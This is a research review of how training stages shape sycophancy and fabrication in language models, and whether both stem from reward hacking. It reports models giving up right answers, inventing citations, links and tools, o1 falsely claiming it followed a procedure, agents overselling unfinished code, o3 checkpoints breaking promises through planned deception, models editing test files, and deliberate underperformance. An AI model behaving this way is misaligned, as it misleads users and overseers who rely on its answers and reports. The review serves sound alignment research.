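*Don't Blame The Preferences* tested SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion) after each main training stage, on three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often the model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question as objections escalate from simple disagreement to arguments with citations. The opinion test measures how often the model picks the user's side of a two-sided question, so a model that ignored the user's view would score about 50%. The ELEPHANT score averages four measures of how far the model validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts users' assumptions.

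The table shows how much each score changed over each stage, in percentage points. SmolLM3 has no RLVR stage.

| Benchmark | Model | Base to SFT | Preference training | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | −12.5 | −5.4 | – |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | −17.9 | +3.3 | +4.1 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | −8.1 | −5.8 | +0.6 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | +20.4 | 0.0 | – |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | +8.0 | +2.2 | +11.7 |
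| Opinions | Tülu 3 | +12.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | +35.4 | −2.4 | – |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | +31.0 | +4.0 | −1.1 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | +27.0 | −0.8 | +0.3 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, sycophancy rose by an average of only 0.3 points. By the end of SFT, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* concludes that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

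The 92% figure understates the importance of the later stages, because the base models already agreed with users' opinions about 72% of the time. Tülu 3's agreement rose by 19.9 points from the base model to the end of preference training, and preference training contributed 7.2 of those points, more than a third. Some models also had little room left to change, such as SmolLM3, which already sided with users on 91.8% of the opinion questions after SFT.

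The largest increase in sycophancy after SFT came from RLVR, which should not have affected it. During RLVR, Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, more than it had risen during SFT and preference training combined. Across the six comparisons for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, RLVR raised sycophancy by an average of 2.9 points and preference training by 1.7. However, most of the RLVR average comes from that 11.7-point rise, and four of the other five changes were smaller than two points.

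### What the stages rewarded

The name of a training stage may not show how responses were graded. According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), the reinforcement learning stage for the chat version of the model used about 172,000 prompts. About 122,000 were maths problems, coding tasks and instructions for which a program could check the responses. The other 50,000 were general chat, and another language model, Qwen3 32B, scored the responses from 0 to 1. For many of these prompts it had a reference answer to compare with, but for open-ended chat it rated the quality of the response without one. Nearly 19,000 of the chat prompts came from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots that includes political debates.

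Olmo 3's RLVR stage included approval-based training with a judge, some of it on material similar to the opinion test. Lambert and colleagues used only program checks in Tülu 3's RLVR stage, and agreement with users' opinions rose by only 1.5 points. This contrast fits the idea that the judge made Olmo 3 more sycophantic.

This evidence is weak, however, because the two stages differed in other ways. Olmo 3's developers removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which let training change the model more freely. They reported that this did not lead to over-optimization, but their published benchmarks included no test of sycophancy. An obvious test is to repeat the stage without the chat prompts and run the opinion test again.

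The preference stages were also unusual tests of approval. For many of Olmo 3's training pairs, the developers took one response from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and another from a version with 0.6 billion, and labelled the larger model's response as better. Training on these pairs teaches a model to resemble a more capable one, which may or may not make it more agreeable. A GPT model judged other pairs, and Tülu 3 also used a language model as judge. The small effect of preference training in these recipes is therefore weak evidence about the effect of training on users' votes, such as the clicks that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's reward.

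The increases during SFT are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Stronger models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the SFT data. Olmo 3's developers, for example, replaced older responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. A model that imitates such responses can pick up sycophancy that the stronger model learned from approval-based training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges that it can't trace this influence.

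The study's researchers also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separated answers agreeing with the user from answers disagreeing, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT data and preference data had similar average scores, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from SFT. Many of the high-scoring datasets involved personas and cheerful words such as "glad".

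This comparison of volume probably understates the effect of preference data, because preference training depends more on the difference between paired responses than on their average. In all three model families, the preferred responses activated the sycophancy direction more strongly than the rejected ones. By this measure, the preference data favoured agreement, even though the benchmark scores often did not rise.

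### Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that deferring to a claim stated alongside the question has a different origin from abandoning an answer after an objection. They tested for both behaviours in 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including every stage of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, using four sets of multiple-choice questions.

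Counting changed answers can mislead, because a model that is very sure of its answer may keep it even if the user's claim influences it strongly. Yao and colleagues therefore measured two quantities:

$$\mathrm{gap}_0 = \log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{push} = \mathrm{gap}_0 - \mathrm{gap}(s)$$

Here $p_0(\hat a)$ is the probability the model gives to its own answer before any suggestion, and $p_0(x)$ is the probability it gives to the option the suggestion will name. The gap measures how firmly the model holds its answer. $\mathrm{gap}(s)$ is the gap after suggestion $s$, so the push is how much the suggestion reduced the gap. The model can switch to the suggested option only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

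Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested option 20%, a gap of 1.1 in natural log-probability. After post-training, the probabilities are 95% and 1%, a gap of 4.6. A suggestion that shifts the gap by 2 towards the suggested option changes the base model's answer but not the post-trained model's, although it influenced both equally. A test that counted only changed answers would rate the post-trained model as less sycophantic.

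Real models behaved much like this. Post-training increased the typical lead of a model's answer by a factor of about 2 to 20, while accuracy on most of the question sets changed by only a few points. The released models often kept their answers because those answers had larger leads, even though suggestions influenced the models no less.

Deference to a claim was already present in every base model. Yao and colleagues varied who made the claim and how confidently, and ranked the versions by how hard each pushed the model. They made ten comparisons between versions, such as a professor's claim against that of a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 cases, the difference went in the same direction for the base model and the released model trained from it.

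Some of this may be simple priming. Merely mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", produced at least half as much push as a professor's statement that the answer was B. In the base models, a professor's statement or the user's own opinion added only about one unit of push beyond the bare mention, which multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by 2.7. In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, it added two to four units, which multiplies the odds by 7 to 55. The Llama models, including Tülu 3, stayed close to their base. Later training therefore made models much more deferential in three of the five families, although Yao and colleagues' account of deference as a property of pretraining fairly describes how models rank sources.

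Giving in to objections followed a different pattern. After the model answered, the user wrote, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without giving a reason or an alternative answer. The three base models that could be tested this way mostly kept their answers, and almost always kept those they held firmly. The released models abandoned more than half of the right answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

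An objection that named another option had a stronger effect. Post-trained models followed "I think the answer is B" on 12–52% of the questions they could answer correctly when it appeared before the question, and on 61–100% when it came as a reply to their answer. OLMo 2 gave up all of its most firmly held answers, but Qwen2.5 gave up only about a quarter of its own, so post-training doesn't inevitably cause this behaviour.

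Preference training also had no consistent effect on how often models gave in. Tülu 3 gave in most often after SFT, and less often after DPO. OLMo 2 gave in more often after every stage. This agrees with the SycEval results in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, where preference training made Tülu 3 less sycophantic and Olmo 3 more so.

OLMo 2 also gives some reason to doubt that a judge caused Olmo 3's late rise in sycophancy. Its last stage was RLVR, and its technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), describes a reward given only for correct answers. The model still became more likely to abandon right answers when users objected. Outcome-based training may therefore increase this kind of sycophancy without a judge, though one model family is thin evidence.

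### Why earlier studies disagreed

Some of the conflict in the earlier research that Yao and colleagues review arises because studies measured different behaviours, either deferring to a claim or giving in to an objection. Perez and colleagues (2022) put the user's opinion in the prompt and found that large pretrained models already agreed with it, and that RLHF made little difference. Wei and colleagues (2023) also found this kind of agreement in large base models. Hong and colleagues (2025) challenged models over several turns and found that post-training made them give in more.

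The type of objection also affects how often a model abandons a right answer. Both 2026 studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, the base model for Tülu 3. It abandoned right answers 59.0% of the time on SycEval, but mostly kept them when the user in Yao and colleagues' study objected without giving a reason. SycEval's objections include arguments and citations, which give a model more reason to change its answer. When the user in Yao and colleagues' study named an alternative answer, the same model switched on about half of the questions, close to its SycEval score.

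Other findings also conflict. Genadi and colleagues (2026) found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave in to a bare challenge about half the time, far more often than the base models in Yao and colleagues' tests. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that giving in grows mainly during preference training, whereas in Tülu 3 it peaked after SFT. A disagreement about opinions is also unresolved. The blogger nostalgebraist ran one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Both studies put the user's opinion in the prompt, so the distinction between claims and objections can't explain the difference.

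### Unanswerable questions before and after outcome training

Most research on how outcome-based training affects fabrication uses questions that have no answer. When a model should say "I don't know", it often has to make something up to answer.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, compared how often four models refused unanswerable questions before and after training that rewarded only right answers. The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the training used about 40,000 competition maths problems. In the tests, the models were instructed to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. Every model refused less often after training, on every test. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusals on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. After training, no model refused more than 16% of the questions on any test, although most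 had rarely refused before it.

In one of their examples, the trained model invents a missing fact. The original problem gives the average of a list of consecutive integers starting at 1 after one number has been erased. The researchers removed the starting point, which made the problem impossible to solve. The model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and used that assumption to reach an answer of 37.

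A failure to refuse is not always a fabrication. A model may honestly overlook that a fact is missing, or it may explain the gap without using the exact words "I don't know", which the test requires. But refusals also dropped on factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. The training had involved only maths, so the models seem to have learned a general habit of answering.

Shi and colleagues reversed most of the effect by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding "I don't know" on those. The three larger models then refused 79–85% of the unanswerable word problems. The smallest model refused only 4%, and it learned to refuse only when the share of unanswerable training problems was raised to 30%. Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 1% after the standard training. Accuracy on answerable problems fell somewhat,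 usually by less than 5 points but by up to 10 on one set of 40 competition problems.

Both versions used outcome-based training, since a program checked every answer. They differed in whether admitting ignorance could earn a reward, which is what the argument about guessing under right-or-wrong scoring predicts. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that teaching a model to refuse unanswerable questions is straightforward and doesn't harm its other abilities. It describes a different side effect, in which models avoided false statements by giving less information.

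*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tracks abstention through the training stages of Tülu 3. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including ones with missing details, false premises or no known answer. A language model judges whether each response abstains, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Abstention generally improved during SFT and DPO, except on questions whose context lacked a necessary detail, where it dropped sharply during SFT. Abstention then got worse during RLVR. Results for the 70-billion-parameter version were consistent with these.

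Factual accuracy in Olmo 3 changed at similar points. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, all four versions that *Olmo 3* reports results for improved during preference training and got worse during reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter chat model rose from 16.5% to 20.7%, then fell to 14.1%. But accuracy could fall because a model invents more answers or because it admits ignorance more often, so these figures alone do not show that fabrication increased.

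### Reasoning and imitation

Outcome-based training usually also teaches a model to reason at length before it answers, and this reasoning may cause some of the fabrication. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they came from. Their reasoning often included doubts, but their final answers were still definite. Letting one of the models reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

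Those two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, had learned to reason by imitating worked examples, without outcome rewards at this stage. DeepSeek had, however, used outcome rewards to train R1, the first model's teacher. A habit of answering everything can therefore pass from one model to another through SFT, as sycophancy can. Either behaviour may appear in one model long after the training that first created it in another.

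In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of reasoning and reward. They measured how often a model with no tools invents one, such as a function that looks up the time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by GRPO to use tools, either with or without a reasoning step before each action, and kept everything else about the training the same. The last column shows the average reward on held-out examples of the training task.

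| Model | Invented tools when none existed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with reasoning, and less with reinforcement learning in general. But the reward column shows that the model that reasoned also learned far more from its training, so it may have invented more tools partly because the reward had changed it more. Comparing models at equal reward would help separate the two explanations.

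Other results do support a role for reasoning. Training only on grade-school maths also made the model invent more tools. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3 models, with no further training, raised the rate of invented tools from 4.1% to 5.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.1% to 8.8% in the 32-billion one. These increases are much smaller than the jump to 90.2%.

The test may also measure some sycophancy. In the condition without tools, users asked the model to use a named tool that did not exist. A model that invents the tool and its output is fabricating, but also going along with the user's false assumption. Researchers could find out how much the user's wording matters by asking for the same information without naming a tool.

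Yin and colleagues applied preference training (DPO) to the model that invented tools 90.2% of the time, using pairs in which the preferred response was an admission that the tool was missing. The rate fell to 55.8%, but the reward on the original task also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. An instruction not to use tools that weren't provided lowered the rate by less than three percentage points.

### Both behaviours in Tülu 3

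Tülu 3 comes closest to a direct test of the division, because separate teams have measured sycophancy and abstention at the same three post-training checkpoints. During RLVR, abstention got worse while the three sycophancy scores rose by only 0.3 to 1.5 points, roughly as the division predicts. During DPO, abstention mostly improved. Agreement with users' opinions rose by 7.2 points, also as predicted, but the model became less likely to abandon right answers and its ELEPHANT score hardly changed, so whether DPO made Tülu 3 more sycophantic depends on the benchmark.

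The RLVR result also has weaknesses. Some AbstentionBench questions rest on false premises, and a model that accepts a user's false premise is arguably being sycophantic. RLVR changed Tülu 3's other benchmark scores only modestly, so a small change in sycophancy would be unsurprising whatever reward was used. A longer RLVR stage might have had more effect.

These patterns also may not hold for the largest models. Yao and colleagues repeated their tests of deference on models with up to 72 billion parameters and got similar results, but their findings about conversation come from models with 7 or 8 billion. The comparisons in *Don't Blame The Preferences* and those by Shi and colleagues also stop at 8 billion. There is only one training run for each recipe, so nobody knows how much the changes at each stage would vary if the developers trained the same model again.

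Olmo 3's developers have already run part of a better experiment. They trained one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with reinforcement learning directly after supervised fine-tuning, and another after supervised fine-tuning and preference training (DPO). Testing both models for sycophancy and fabrication would show how outcome rewards affect a model that has had no preference training, but the developers compared them only on abilities such as maths, coding and following instructions. About a fifth of the prompts in the reinforcement learning data were general chat scored by a judge, so a clean test would also have to exclude those prompts.

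## Whether both behaviours have one cause

Some of the evidence fits poorly with two separate causes. Training on user satisfaction taught Liang and colleagues' shop assistant to invent product features, and Olmo 3 sided with users' opinions more often after a training stage that relied mostly on program checks. A rival view, that sycophancy and fabrication are one failure whose form depends on the grader, can explain both results.

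### The argument

The argument starts from the limits of grading. A grader registers only part of what matters about a response. A reward model turns truthfulness, tone and helpfulness into one number, and a test suite turns a whole program into a pass or a fail. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the difference as

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^\star(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

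where $r^\star$ is the value the developer actually cares about in response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\tilde r$ is the reward. A valid proof and an invented one can earn the same reward although their true values are far apart.

The second premise is that training makes whatever gets more reward more common, whether or not the developer wanted it. These two premises are not enough, because training does not favour one response over another when both get the same reward. The misleading response must also get more reward on average. It often can, because it is easier to produce than what it imitates.

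Suppose a rater shares every user's opinion and rewards answers that agree with it. If users are right 40% of the time, a model that always answers accurately earns the reward 40% of the time, and a model that always agrees earns it every time. Now suppose a grader reads an agent's report without inspecting the work, and rewards reports of success. If the agent can finish 40% of its tasks, it earns the reward 40% of the time by reporting honestly and every time by claiming success. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the first model learns to agree and the second learns to say that it has finished. Wang and colleagues treat sycophancy and unfaithful reasoning as different ways of exploiting the same gap.

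They also call reward hacking inevitable, which goes too far. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which builds on their framework, points out that a single score can rank responses perfectly for a particular task. In the examples above, a model would gain nothing by misleading a rater who looked up the answer or a grader who inspected the work.

Wang and colleagues' own classification keeps much of the division between approval and outcomes, listing sycophancy as typical of RLHF and other preference training, and fabricated reasoning as typical of RLVR. The two views therefore differ only in unusual cases. If the grader's blind spots cause both behaviours, approval-based training should produce fabrication when raters cannot check the facts, and outcome-based training should produce responses shaped to please when the check is somebody's judgment.

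### Raters who cannot check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of what approval does when errors are hard to spot. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model had to choose between two possible answers and argue for its choice. In one version, the reward came from a model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and in another, from a model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

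A second model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated raters with a simple rule. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because their evaluators in a pilot study had mostly tried two or three easy tests on each program.

The researchers then had people judge responses to 250 questions for each task, without telling them which responses came from the trained model. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten university students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments. The table shows how training changed the results.

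| Task and reward | Approval, in points | Judgments that were mistaken | Wrong responses that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers and programs were hardly more correct after training, but people approved them more often. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the higher approval. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

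Some of the wrong answers came with invented evidence. In one case, the trained model supported its answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The model had invented evidence before RLHF too, but some of it had been nonsensical or irrelevant. This part of the analysis was qualitative, and it suggests that approval-based training made fabrication more convincing, but not that it made it more frequent.

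The programming experiment counts as outcome-based training under the definitions here, because a program assigned the reward. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test. This fits the one-cause view well, because two weak tests and a hurried person miss similar errors, so a model that learns to satisfy one may also satisfy the other.

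The question-answering results have a serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passages. The model in training received passages cut so short that they lacked the answer to 86–88% of the questions. It therefore could not learn to answer those questions correctly, and the reward models could not have identified correct answers. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

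They then repaired the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model by giving the grader and the model the full passages, switching to the newer Llama 3.1 and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of staying near chance. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also found that the code cut short about a third of the programming problems, but they did not rerun that experiment.

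Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that withholding the passage from the task-specific reward model is realistic, because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long article either.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It does less damage to the narrower claim that the one-cause view needs, since accuracy improved greatly once the grader could see the evidence and the model could read it. But when Chandna and colleagues restored the original cuts to the passages while keeping the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. A grader that can't see the evidence may therefore not be enough to cause reward hacking. This test is weak, though, because accuracy that starts at chance has little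 room to fall, and accuracy does not measure whether the arguments contained inventions.

Citations offer another test, because a reader who doesn't look up a reference can't tell whether it is real. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve checkpoints of open models. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had obscure ones and a third had none. Post-training raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%.

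Naboulsi's clearest result came from changing only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in post-trained models but lowered it in the three original base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. A fourth base model, added later, also fabricated more when asked for citations, so the evidence is stronger for the rise in post-trained models than for the fall in base models. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect.

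Naboulsi trained a preference model only on surface features of citations, not on whether the cited works existed, to find out what a careless grader would reward. The model scored the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, largely because that output contained more citations. A rater who counted sources without checking them would also reward output with more citations.

However, Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, and it did not. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven. A model that obeys requests for sources would behave in much the same way, and the study did not change any model's reward. Liang and colleagues' shop experiment is better evidence on this point because it compared the same model before and after training on a known reward.

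### Outcomes that somebody has to judge

The other prediction concerns tasks on which a grader has to judge whether the result looks right. An early example is OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024. OpenAI's monitor flagged 0.8% of the model's responses as deceptive, and in 0.38% of all responses the written reasoning suggested that the model knew its answer was wrong. This happened mainly when users asked for references that the model could not look up. When one user wanted more references about brownies, the model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't retrieve web addresses and planned to give "actual or plausible links". It then listed a dozen references that did not exist.

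Some AI safety researchers attributed o1's invented links to the way its answers were graded. They supposed that in part of its training, another AI model scored answers by how good they looked, but could not open links or see the reasoning in which o1 planned to invent them. If no other part of the reward penalised dead links, an invented link would have scored as well as a real one, and o1 could always invent one.

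This hypothesis predicts similar behaviour wherever a judge can't tell a right answer from one that only looks right, such as in advanced mathematics. OpenAI's o1 supplied "proofs" of a statement and of its opposite when asked for each, which weakly supports the prediction. When asked separately, o1-preview answered that users generally want links that work, so it had not misunderstood the request. But the word "plausible" in its reasoning can simply mean reasonable, and a model can remember many real web addresses without looking them up. The reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of a plan to deceive than it first appears. OpenAI has also not published the rewards used in training.

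Halstead and Westover, who studied o3-mini's false claims about factoring a number, also compared o1 with o1-preview, which bears more directly on the grader. They report that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, but not o1-preview, to follow the company's written rules. The reward model in this stage sees the answer but not the reasoning. They asked both models to run a factoring program by hand, exactly as written, and then say whether they had skipped any steps.

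o1-preview and the later model, o1, each gave about 30 responses to each of five versions of the prompt. o1-preview falsely claimed to have followed the procedure in 61 responses and admitted that it hadn't in 60. o1 made the false claim in 123 responses and the admission in only 3. The remaining responses did neither or failed because of usage limits. The one-cause view predicts this result when a grader judges a model's account of its work without seeing the work.

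OpenAI may have changed other parts of o1's training too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of this stage. The request required checking about 2,500 possible factors by hand, so the models may also have treated it as an invitation to pretend. Under OpenAI's rules at the time, the instruction not to lie ranked at the same level as a user's requests, so a later request could override it.

Halstead and Westover's explanation of why a hint that the number is prime encourages lying doesn't fit one of their own results, in which o1-preview lied less often with the hint than without it. Two of their prompts differed only in whether they included the hint. Among responses that clearly lied or admitted the truth, the model lied in 12 of 23 with the hint and 15 of 18 without it. These numbers are small, though, and o1-preview had supposedly not received the training that teaches the strategy.

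False assurances about skipped steps are fabrication, not sycophancy, because the user had expressed no view. Meta's rubric experiment comes closer to showing that a judged outcome can produce sycophancy, because changing only the judge's instructions changed how often models agreed inappropriately. Naboulsi also describes work by Qi and colleagues (2026), who ran reinforcement learning in 80 environments chosen for being easy to exploit and flagged reasoning they call "grader sycophancy" in 27% of episodes. But in those episodes the model was trying to satisfy its grader, which may reward answers the user disagrees with.

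A model has more opportunities to impress a judge on longer tasks. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes AI agents that oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. The essay reports one user's experience, mainly with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on hard tasks with results that are difficult to check.

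In one example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it acknowledged that it hadn't.

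Greenblatt calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking, in which the model tries to look successful, possibly at the expense of other goals. He mainly blames how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. A grader that can't verify a long piece of work has to judge it by how complete it looks, so it may reward the model for skipping a difficult part and not mentioning it.

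This closely matches the one-cause view, but Greenblatt did not observe the training and is guessing about it. Greenblatt also acknowledges that some failures may come from inability, and that unusually hard, long-running tasks make the behaviour more common and more visible. Other users had told Greenblatt that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversold its work less.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

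None of this evidence shows whether models have learned to think about graders. A model might agree with users only because agreement earned rewards, or it might have learned a more general habit of working out what the grader wants and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for the more general habit in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour.

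A reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically when the grader rewards what the developer wants. To separate them, the researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed the models' beliefs in three steps:

1. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as memos, articles and training manuals, set in a fictional world where OpenAI's code grader rewards one way of writing Python. Another 4,600 documents describe a second party, such as users, who prefer the opposite. None of the documents shows a model acting on either preference.
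2. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a set in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. Both copies perform the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses the style in question.

They needed the second party because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too. They put the beliefs into training documents rather than the prompt because models might disbelieve an odd statement in a prompt, or recognise it as a test. The measure is

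$$\Delta_f = \mathrm{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the model uses style $f$ when it has learned that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the opposite. The other term reverses these preferences. The logit, or log-odds, gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 1% to 10% counts as 2.40 and a rise from 50% to 59% as 0.36. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's.

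Højmark and colleagues first tried this on three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party each time on short Python tasks, but on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this is mainly because that version was weakly trained and the original model already favoured the grader. Either way, changes between versions of a model are more reliable than the size of any single gap.

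The main experiment used four checkpoints from o3's capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training. The researchers made 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU laws. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly against each of the other parties. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed much less. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others, including ordinary programming exercises.

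Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

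| o3 checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. In one transcript, the model from late in training planned in its reasoning to make the promise and then break it, and called this "explicit deception". In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators, the difference was also small early in training and large late in training.

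The late model broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they taught it to lie. Only the belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, which suggests that the model may already have been acting as though graders reward finished tasks. The early checkpoint is harder to interpret. Both sets of documents made it break fewer promises, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty.

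Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with outcome rewards on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. For one coding style on short Python tasks, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. The same documents about OpenAI's grader and leadership may have had less effect on a model from another company. Most other styles and tasks showed increases too, although the promise-breaking task gave unclear results for Kimi.

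These results support the idea that outcome-based training can create a general habit of doing what the model believes the grader rewards. Such a model would report honestly if it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and might claim false success if it believed the grader rewarded finished work. It would also be expected to flatter users if it believed the grader rewarded flattery, but the study did not measure sycophancy. The late checkpoints also followed the grader when users preferred something else, so their habit was not a general eagerness to please people.

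The evidence of an increase during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. The method also needed much adjustment before it worked reliably. If a new model showed no reward-seeking, the researchers would not know whether the model lacked the habit or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

The lack of safety training mainly limits what can be concluded about released products from the figures. OpenAI compared the late capabilities checkpoint with the released o3 on similar tasks. In the test with falsified records, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and written reasoning about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model reasoned about oversight less or only wrote down less of that reasoning. In an impossible coding task, such written reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where high scores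 had unwelcome consequences, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The 87% rate of broken promises therefore does not show how often the released o3 would break a promise.

### A shared description and a shared mechanism

Two behaviours can fit the same description of training without sharing a mechanism inside the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that an optimizer doesn't have to represent a grader's weakness to exploit it. It only has to keep the outputs that score well. A model could learn from raters to agree and, separately, learn from tests to claim success, with the two habits connected only because both earned rewards.

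Some evidence points to a common mechanism. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured how well models predict what a flawed grader for coding tasks will accept. Visible hacking appeared only in models that could make these predictions, and instruction tuning and RLHF seemed to strengthen this ability. If so, approval-based training can help a model learn what a coding test will accept. The paper also found that safety behaviour could partly stop models from acting on what they had learned, so a model can predict what its grader will accept without exploiting it.

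Højmark and colleagues cite further evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5. The model internally distinguished environments that were easy to hack from those that were not, and this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Such a representation could in principle influence both flattery and false reports, but nobody appears to have tested this.

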